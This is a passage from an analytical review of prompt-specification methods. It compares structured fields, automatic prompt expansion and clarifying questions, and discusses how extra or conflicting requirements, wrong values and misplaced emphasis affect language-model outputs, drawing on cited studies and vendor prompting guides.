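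Training could also get people to state more of what they want. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), by Ma and colleagues, is about training people to state their requirements to language models. *Less Back-and-Forth* cites it for the point that tools for improving prompts don't replace human judgment when the requirements are subtle. Someone with this training could write a complete request in an empty text box, so a benefit from training wouldn't show that fields help.

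*Less Back-and-Forth* compares three ways of making a request. The researchers ran eight tasks on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, using a raw prompt, a prompt improved with a checklist, and a raw prompt that told the model to ask questions before answering:

| Prompt | Average score out of 8 | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
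| Clarifying questions | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The study shows the value of the extra facts, but not what information a checklist would elicit from users, because the researchers wrote the checklist prompts themselves. "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a seven-day trip for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. The largest gain was in coding, from 4.67 to 7.83. One raw coding prompt, "Generate code for user input", became a request for a Python program that checks for palindromes.

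Questions may have done worse than the checklist partly because they gave the model less information. The published templates allow exactly three short questions, which might not cover all the details in the vacation prompt. The result also varied by system. Claude did slightly better with questions than with the checklist (7.38 against 7.25), while Grok did much worse (5.50 against 7.38), sometimes because its final answer strayed from the task.

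The researchers scored the outputs without blind raters, and a different person handled each system, so some of the gap between Grok and Claude could come from differences between the scorers. The turn counts are weak evidence of effort because nobody followed up on weak answers to the raw prompts. A real user who got a generic vacation plan would probably have written again.

### How PPS expands a short request

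Filling in eight fields takes work, so Peng's platform can do most of it automatically. Peng describes the process in the first study:

1. The user types a sentence, which becomes the "what" field.
2. The platform sends the sentence to a language model, with instructions that cast the model as a professional business analyst and project manager.
3. The model fills in the other seven fields in a single call. It infers the purpose from the task, the audience from the usual professional setting, and the time and place from the conventions of the subject. For method, length and tone it relies on standard methods, typical outputs and professional norms.
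4. The user reviews this draft and can change any field.
5. The platform converts the fields into ordinary language for the model that will write the output.

Peng skipped the fourth step in the experiments with automatic expansion. In the second study, Peng had DeepSeek-V3 expand each short request into about 1,000 words and gave the expanded version to the writing models without review.

Everything in the third step comes from what is typical of such tasks. The business role may also push the draft towards executives and strategic decisions, which would suit the publisher better than the student who wanted a survey of research. Because the expansion model samples words with some randomness, the same sentence could produce a report for investors on one run and for teachers on the next. That difference can't reflect what the user wants, because the user hasn't changed between runs.

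### What an expansion can add

Suppose the expansion model sees only the short request, and let v again be the publisher's choice of country. The choice can reach the output only through the short request and then the expansion, so the data processing inequality gives:

> I(v; output) ≤ I(v; expanded request) ≤ I(v; short request)

If the short request contains no hint about the country, all three quantities are zero. The expansion can include "India", but only as a guess, and a longer expansion doesn't make that guess more likely to be right.

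A structured prompt can therefore reduce uncertainty about the user's intent when the user writes it, but not when a model generates it from the short request alone. Peng's encoding loss would drop to zero even when the model writes the prompt, because the expanded prompt states a value for every dimension.

The argument doesn't apply to a tool that has information beyond the request. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a "mediator" model that draws on patterns in past interactions to rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions. The rewriting significantly reduced the loss of performance in long conversations. If the past interactions come from the same user, they can reveal private values that the current message omits.

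Expanded prompts still scored well above plain ones in Peng's third study, which could happen in several ways without any information about the individual user. One way is by asking for conventional details. Yang and colleagues found that models often leave out things most people would want, such as a warning about weather that could disrupt a trip. An expansion that asks for weather warnings makes the writing model more likely to include them, and this requires only general knowledge about travellers.

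The expansion model may also be better than the writing model at guessing what people usually mean. In the third study, Qwen-Max wrote the expansions, and Gemini averaged only about 3.7 on plain requests in Chinese and Japanese. Gemini may have benefited from Qwen-Max's guesses, or just from a detailed plan to follow. Having Gemini write its own expansion before answering would help separate these explanations.

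Finally, an expanded prompt calls for more sections, figures and examples, and the judge may reward this completeness as a sign that the output serves the user. In the second study, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the expansions, produced a third of the outputs and judged all of them. Peng acknowledges that the model may have favoured its own style of expansion.

According to Peng, the second study's central finding is that expanded prompts did not differ significantly from manual ones in goal alignment. Peng concludes that one sentence can achieve alignment comparable to specifying all eight dimensions by hand. But the judge compared each output with its own specification, and the study had no real users whose wishes either prompt could have misrepresented.

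### What happened when users corrected the draft

Peng's 50-person study had real users with their own tasks. Each person used their usual AI model and started a new chat for each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 3.16 | |
| Expansion without changes | 3.66 | +0.50 |
| Expansion after the user's corrections | 4.04 | +0.38 |

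Peng attributes the first increase to expansion and the second to the users' adjustments. This fits the argument above. Conventional detail could account for the 0.50 points, and the users' corrections could have added private values that the expansion model had no access to.

Of the 50 participants, 16 said the draft needed no changes, 25 adjusted one or two dimensions and nine adjusted three or more. Peng emphasises that 82% changed at most two. But 68% changed at least one, and one wrong value can spoil a report, as with the publisher's country.

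The 16 people who needed no changes could also serve as a control group, because their second and third prompts should have been the same. If their satisfaction still rose, something other than the corrections must have contributed. If it stayed the same, the other 34 people must have gained about 0.56 points on average, slightly more than the average gain from the expansion across all 50 people. Peng doesn't report results for the two groups separately.

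The main weakness is that all participants used the prompts in the same order, so they had read two answers to their own request by the time they corrected the draft. A publisher who had just read two reports on the world market would be much more likely to specify India, with or without a form. Peng accepts that structure, practice and a clearer idea of the task almost certainly all contributed to the improvement. A useful control would let some people rewrite their one-sentence request after reading the first answer, without seeing any fields.

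The study also didn't test empty fields. Some participants said that 5W3H had organised scattered ideas or shown them where to start, but they were reacting to a draft that a model had already filled in. A draft may help people notice what they want by giving them something to disagree with, but it may also lead them to accept a plausible value they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The satisfaction scores don't distinguish between these effects.

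Participants also reported needing an average of 1.62 rounds of interaction with 5W3H, down from 4.05 without it. The share who needed five or more rounds fell from 32% to 8%. The results don't include a separate figure for the uncorrected expansion, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from the users' corrections. They also leave out the time people spent reading and editing the draft, which could cancel out some of the saving.

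Peng recruited participants through personal networks and social media, and 64% of them worked in technology or engineering. People in the founder's network may have rated the platform generously. But a few participants mistook the expanded prompt for the finished answer, which may have lowered its ratings. The AI refused one person's task under all three conditions.

An earlier survey of 20 people is weaker evidence. Peng asked existing users of the platform to recall how many follow-up prompts they typically needed before and after adopting 5W3H. The average they recalled fell from 3.33 to 1.13. People who had tried the platform and given up were unlikely to be in the sample, and those who stayed may have learned to write better requests in the meantime. The reported shares of respondents by field of work (54.5%, 36.4% and 9.1%) also don't match whole numbers of people out of 20, so they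 may come from a different set of responses.

### Letting the model ask

A clarifying question can get a private value from the user without making them fill in every field. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested whether models ask better questions when they first consider what the possible answers would rule out. In their method, the model samples possible solutions, generates several candidate questions, works out how each solution would answer each question, and asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly.

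In the animal-guessing game, the researchers scored the final guesses from 0 to 10 according to how highly the model ranked the right animal. After ten questions, GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 with this method and 4.9 when it asked whatever seemed most informative. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.8 with the method and 5.5 without it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote five questions and picked the best one without the calculation, it scored 6.6, so most of its gain came from having a choice of questions.

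Kobalczyk and colleagues also applied the method to programming. A yes-or-no question asked whether a proposed test was correct, and an open question asked what the program should return for a given input. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o-mini's programs that passed the hidden tests after four questions:

| Programming problems | Type of question | Ordinary questions | Chosen by information gain |
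|---|---|---|---|
| APPS (harder) | Yes or no | 62.9 | 75.3 |
| APPS (harder) | Open | 75.1 | 87.2 |
| HumanEval (simpler) | Yes or no | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| HumanEval (simpler) | Open | 83.5 | 83.8 |

Before any questions, accuracy was about 35% on APPS and 70% on HumanEval. The open questions helped more, as the information-gain account predicts, but they would take a person more effort to answer.

Some of these gains may have come from catching errors. Each answer became a test, and the researchers discarded programs that failed it, which would raise accuracy even if the original request had been clear. The answers also came from running correct reference code. A publisher asked about a report's purpose may misunderstand the question or not have decided yet, so their answer can't filter reports as reliably.

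Kobalczyk and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that questions can help real people. The study found that answering a model's questions could take less effort than writing a prompt and could reveal considerations people hadn't anticipated, which suggests that questions can have an elicitation effect too.

### The cost of each question

Pu and colleagues tested questions on longer tasks by giving agents a way to ask a simulated user for the information missing from their instructions. On MCP-Atlas, the benchmark for using software tools, they found large gains:

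| Model and number of pieces missing | Success without asking | Success when able to ask | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, one piece | 60.5% | 73.7% | 13.2 points |
| Opus 4.5, two pieces | 38.7% | 80.6% | 41.9 points |
| GPT-5.2, one piece | 44.7% | 68.4% | 23.7 points |
| GPT-5.2, two pieces | 40.3% | 77.4% | 37.1 points |

Asking clarifying questions recovered much, but not all, of the loss. The simulated user had the original instructions and would answer any question about the missing pieces. A real user who hadn't decided on a country would be less helpful.

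Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each gained 32 points overall on this benchmark, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. A model must notice that information is missing to benefit from being able to ask. In code repair, Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything, and Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%.

Pu and colleagues also changed what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. They measured the gain in partial progress on 300 attempts:

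| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy and not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 62 questions beyond the busy user's 124 added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added only 2.3, so the later questions were evidently less useful on average. A question about the country is probably worth interrupting the publisher for, but one about the colour of the table's header isn't.

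### Details that arrive over several turns

Clarifying questions also spread a request over several messages, and models have trouble combining the information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. One arithmetic problem about making snowballs began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" A simulated user then revealed the other facts, such as how fast Jay works and how quickly the snowballs melt, at most one per message.

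Across 15 models and six types of task, performance was 39% lower on average when models received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into one bulleted prompt preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the loss came mostly from spreading the facts over several turns. Because the bulleted prompt had nearly the same content as the original instruction, comparing the two also tests the effect of layout, and listing the facts separately brought no overall gain.

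Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. For example, a model might write the publisher a report on the world market. When told that the directors care about India, it might then add a section on that country instead of starting again. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes similar failures, in which a detail the model invented in one turn persisted through later turns and led to a wrong answer.

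Repeating the user's facts helped, but not as much as providing them all at the start. Laban and colleagues tested this on four of the task types:

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one bulleted prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, repeating earlier pieces in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
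| One at a time, repeating everything at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

By the final message in the last row, GPT-4o had the same facts as in the bulleted prompt, but it scored 14.3 points lower. The difference seems to come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts. After a long exchange, the publisher would probably do better to start a new chat with the settled facts in one message.

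Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Training can reduce the drop much further. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a request spread over several turns as they would to the same request given all at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

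Clarifying questions can still help despite these results. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' experiment released facts gradually, and the models often tried to answer before they had them all. A model that asks about everything important before it starts writing avoids producing a wrong draft early and then relying on it. The gains in Pu and colleagues' study also show that getting the missing facts can help much more than the extra exchange hurts.

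### Choosing a method

Fixed fields suit people who make the same kind of request repeatedly and know which details vary. A publisher that commissions a market report every month could have fields for the country, the readers and the decision the report will inform, and keep the usual length and tone in a template. Fields are less useful for an unfamiliar task because they may omit the detail that matters most.

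Expansion works well when most conventional choices would do and the user can easily spot a bad one. Someone planning a first trip to Tokyo may not think to specify a daily budget, but can tell at once whether the proposed one is too high. If the user can't judge the draft or won't read it, expansion is a poor choice unless a typical answer is good enough.

Clarifying questions are best when a few values that only the user knows would change the whole output, and the user is available to answer. They are especially valuable before long tasks, where a wrong assumption could waste hours of work. If the user is away, the model would do better to state its assumptions prominently than to stop and wait for an answer about a minor detail.

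The methods also work together. Peng suggests that a model could respond to an ambiguous request by showing the user a draft of the eight fields. The draft could also leave private values blank instead of guessing them. For the publisher, the model could propose a length, a tone and a method, and ask which country the report should cover, who will read it and what they have to decide. It could then combine the answers and the approved defaults into one brief and write the report from it.

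## When more dimensions make outputs worse

Adding dimensions to a request can backfire in four ways. They call for different remedies, so it helps to be able to tell them apart:

| Problem | Example for the publisher | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Too many demands at once | Forty requirements for one report | The model drops requirements that it meets when they stand alone, and cutting any few of the others helps |
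| Conflicting demands | Profile ten competitors in depth, in 500 words | One of two particular requirements always fails, and cutting the other fixes it |
| A wrong or invented value | "Who: investors" | The report follows the prompt, but the directors can't use it |
| Misplaced emphasis | A prompt that ranks tone above the recommendation | The report covers everything, but a minor point dominates it |

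### Too many demands at once

Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19 requirements together, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. The decline varied by requirement. GPT-4o used analogies and examples 81.3% less often, and Llama mentioned transport options 63.9% less often, although neither requirement obviously conflicted with the others.

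Stating a requirement in a crowded prompt still seems better than omitting it. In the same study, omitting requirements lowered the rate by 22.6% on average, more than crowding did. Overload is therefore a reason to remove only the requirements the model would meet without being told.

Newer models can handle far longer lists if the requirements are simple. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* repeats a 2025 test in which a model writes a business report containing a list of given words. Models from 2025 began to miss words when the list reached around 200 to 300. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. Arize, which sells tools for testing AI systems, checked only that each word appeared.

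Models can follow far fewer rules when an answer has to meet all of them and some are harder. The essays in Eliav's experiment also needed a set number of paragraphs and a length within a given range. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80.

Some of this fall is arithmetic. If a model meets each requirement 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all n of them with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 85% for eight requirements and 45% for forty. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on strict constraints, such as avoiding a letter, and found little correlation between failures on different constraints. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models reached this limit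 at three or fewer. Asking models to plan first didn't help, and giving them five attempts raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

These constraints were hard even individually, with an average pass rate of about 71%, so the limits don't carry over to facts such as who will read a report. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, set tasks closer to the publisher's. Models wrote documents that had to meet requirements about content as well as form. In some tasks each requirement applied to one section of an outline. In others there was no outline, and every requirement applied to the whole document. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, with short outlines in the first two columns:

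| Model | Few requirements per section | Most requirements per section | Requirements on the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The first two columns use the same topics and outlines, so comparing them shows fairly well how much extra requirements lower the score. The drop was 0.04 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. The last column matters for prompt frameworks because audience, tone and length usually apply to the whole document. But those tasks came from a separate set, and GPT-5 nano slightly outscored GPT-5.5 on them, so a limited capacity for instructions can't fully explain the results.

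An LLM judge scored the content requirements, and such judges can be lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a study by Harada and colleagues in which a judge scored models at 0.657 for following ten instructions at once, while a programmatic check scored them at 0.213.

Extra requirements therefore worsen outputs much less than they used to, though mainly when the requirements are simple and the model is strong. Eight short facts shouldn't overload a current frontier model, but eight dimensions can hold many more than eight requirements. In Peng's prompt for a New York guide, the "how much" field alone sets the number of days, attractions, restaurants and neighbourhoods, plus a budget and a length.

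Extra requirements can also make a model worse at the main task. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal (2026) that combined arithmetic problems with requirements about the form of the answer. One model's accuracy on the problems fell from 93% to 27%.

### GPT-4o in Japanese

In the framework comparison, GPT-4o scored 4.600 for goal alignment on Japanese tasks with automatically expanded 5W3H prompts and 4.950 with plain requests. The whole loss came from business tasks, where the expanded prompts averaged 4.450, and technical tasks, where they averaged 4.350. Travel tasks scored 5.000 with both kinds of prompt. Peng calls the problem *encoding overhead* and offers an informal relation to describe it:

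> change in goal alignment ≈ gain(structure) − overhead(dimensions × task complexity / model capacity)

Claude scored 4.950 and 5.000 on the same business and technical prompts, which fits the idea that GPT-4o lacked the capacity to follow them. But GPT-4o scored 4.917 in Japanese with manually written prompts that had the same eight dimensions, so the number of dimensions can't explain the loss.

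The expanded prompts may have included too many requirements. According to Peng, the judge noted that outputs lacked figures, visual elements and a complete structure, which the prompts had explicitly required. The one-sentence request included none of these requirements. If the judge was checking the outputs against the expanded prompts, GPT-4o lost marks for omitting extras that the expansion model had added. Removing the extras while keeping all eight fields would test this explanation.

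Peng's relation is also difficult to test as it stands. Without separate measures of the gain and the overhead, it is consistent with any result, because a rise in the score can be explained as the gain exceeding the overhead and a fall as the reverse.

### Demands that conflict

Conflicts between fields are easy to create because each field can look reasonable on its own. The publisher might ask for a cautious tone in one field and a firm yes or no in another. A model could satisfy both by giving a clear answer and stating its uncertainty, but it might hedge so much that the directors can't find the recommendation.

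Vasileva also gave models pairs of constraints that no text could satisfy together, such as avoiding the letter "e" and including the word "telephone". In these clashes, models included the required text 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits clashed with a requirement about numbers, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. All 15 models favored the same constraint in each type of clash. A user who cared more about the constraint that models tend to drop would have to state that it comes first.

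Instructions from different places can also clash. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes requests to its coding agent, Claude Code, that included both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Anthropic found that Claude could usually work out what the user meant, but had to think harder. The same could happen if the publisher's saved template asks for brief answers and the new request asks for detail.

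### Choosing which requirements to state

A developer who reuses a prompt can search for the requirements worth stating. Yang and colleagues built an optimiser that treats each requirement as a switch, which is on if the prompt states it. Nineteen switches allow 524,288 combinations, so the optimiser tries only a few:

1. It builds a prompt from one combination of requirements.
2. It runs the prompt on example inputs.
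3. It measures how often the outputs meet each requirement, including those the prompt omits.
4. It uses the scores so far to pick a promising combination to try next.

The method works because of the third step. If the model meets a requirement by default, switching off the instruction for it doesn't make the output worse and leaves fewer instructions to interfere with one another.

With a limit of nine prompts and Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the optimiser improved results by an average of 3.8 percentage points over prompts that stated 19 requirements:

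| Task | All 19 requirements stated | Selected requirements | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% | 77.3% | 342 → 187 |
| Giving travel advice | 80.3% | 81.0% | 299 → 170 |
| Writing product descriptions | 83.5% | 92.2% | 303 → 147 |

Yang and colleagues report token savings of 41 to 45%, though these averages imply 43 to 51%. Most of the improvement came from product descriptions, and the gain for travel advice was small enough to be due to chance. Even for travel advice, a prompt with just over half the words did no worse. The optimiser dropped 52.8% of all requirements and 77.0% of formatting requirements, which models often meet without being told.

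Making the prompt longer didn't reliably help. When a general-purpose tool from OpenAI expanded the travel prompts to about 1,233 tokens, the score fell slightly, to 79.8%. A second optimiser, by Yang and colleagues, rewrote the prompts using feedback on each requirement and gained 5.8 points on average, more than the first. It put requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and dropped some. This suggests that organisation can matter when there are 19 requirements, but the optimiser also changed the wording and content, so the gain can't be attributed to organisation alone.

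Both optimisers need example inputs and an automatic check for every requirement, which makes them impractical for a single report. They also weight all requirements equally, so a missing visa warning, which could ruin a trip, lowers the score by the same amount as a missing summary.

### A wrong or invented value

A wrong value for a dimension may do more harm when the model follows instructions better. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". If an expansion tool has wrongly put "investors" in the audience field, a model like this will probably write a thorough report for investors. A model that follows instructions less closely might have ignored the field.

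A value can also be right for most requests and wrong for a particular one. Claude Code's system prompt used to limit comments in code to one short line. Anthropic writes that this was wrong for some very complex code and for users with their own preferences. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells the model to match the surrounding code instead. Similarly, if the publisher's monthly template always specified India, it would be wrong in a month when the directors asked about Kenya.

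### Emphasis on the wrong dimension

A prompt can also contain the right values but the wrong priorities. In Peng's weighting experiment, swapping the weights of the most and least important dimensions lowered fidelity to 0.750 on ten tasks. Another round, with 20 tasks, gave a smaller drop, to 0.861.

In both rounds, equal weights, weights suited to the task and weights with random distortions of up to 30% all gave scores between 0.959 and 0.994. In the round with the larger drop, the effect depended heavily on the task and the model:

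| Task and model | Equal weights | Swapped weights |
|---|---|---|
| Business, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.996 | 0.817 |
| Business, Qwen-Max | 0.996 | 0.946 |
| Business, Kimi | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Technical, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.375 |
| Technical, Qwen-Max | 0.994 | 0.569 |
| Technical, Kimi | 1.000 | 0.806 |

The technical averages seem to come from only four tasks, so their exact values aren't reliable. Satisfaction ratings fell in every row, even for Kimi's business reports, where fidelity didn't fall. But Peng calculated those ratings with the swapped weights, so they don't show how satisfied a user with the original priorities would be.

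Peng concludes that completeness matters more than precise weights, but the experiment doesn't test completeness, because every prompt included all eight dimensions.

Few users write numerical weights, but they add emphasis with capital letters, repetition or by putting something first. In the tender experiment, a prominent tag for the customer led more answers to open with the customer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", written to make older models use a tool, can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use it too often. It recommends phrasing the request normally instead.

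### What developers now recommend

Anthropic's guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still tells users to be specific about the output they want. It compares the model to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the organisation works. It suggests testing a prompt by showing it to a colleague who knows little about the task, because anything that confuses the colleague will probably confuse the model.

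The guide also recommends explaining the purpose of an instruction. Instead of writing "NEVER use ellipses", a user could explain that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can generalise from this, perhaps by avoiding other symbols that are hard to read aloud. Anthropic gives no measurements for this example, but purpose may be an efficient dimension to state because one reason can replace several instructions.

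OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome and let the model choose how to reach it. It also advises developers to define what counts as success and to add specific instructions where the product needs them. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. It also recommends that files describing a project to the model leave out what the model can find for itself and concentrate on the project's unusual features. The coding tests may not have detected changes that matter to some users, such as the style of comments. The model in those tests could also read the project's files, whereas the publisher's intentions aren't in any file unless someone has written them down.

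The two companies broadly agree that users should specify the result, the reason for it and anything unusual, but leave out steps the model can plan itself. In 5W3H, "how to do" is therefore the first field to consider leaving blank.

### Deciding what to state in one request

A user can apply the same idea to each dimension by comparing two costs:

> State it if: chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of stating it

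The cost of stating a dimension includes the time needed to choose a value and the risk of crowding out or contradicting something else. Suppose this comes to two minutes for each of the publisher's dimensions. The other numbers below are also invented, and each assumes that the prompt already states the dimensions above it:

| Dimension | Chance of a wrong guess | Minutes lost if wrong | Expected loss in minutes | Decision |
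|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country: India | 85% | 60 | 51 | State |
| Purpose: decide whether to launch | 70% | 60 | 42 | State |
| Period: 2025 onwards | 30% | 20 | 6 | State |
| Readers: the directors | 20% | 20 | 4 | State |
| Length: 1,500 words | 60% | 5 | 3 | State |
| Method: segments, then competitors | 20% | 5 | 1 | Leave out |
| Format: one table | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | Leave out |
| Tone: plain and cautious | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | Leave out |

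The resulting prompt has 34 words, compared with 61 for the full version:

> Analyse India's online education market for the directors of a textbook publisher, who must decide whether to launch a service there. Recommend whether they should, in about 1,500 words, using figures from 2025 onwards.

The most important decisions don't depend on precise estimates. Stating the country would be worthwhile even if the model guessed it correctly 96% of the time, because a report on the wrong country is useless. The case for stating the readers and the length is less clear, and a publisher who could easily shorten the report might leave out the length.

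Longer tasks can justify specifying more dimensions. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that the model has to make its best guess whenever it reaches something the user hasn't specified, and that more work brings more of these unknowns. If an agent spent a day researching competitors and building a financial model, choosing the wrong segments could waste most of that work, so the method would be worth stating too. For a single report, the publisher can leave out the table and ask for one later if the directors want it.
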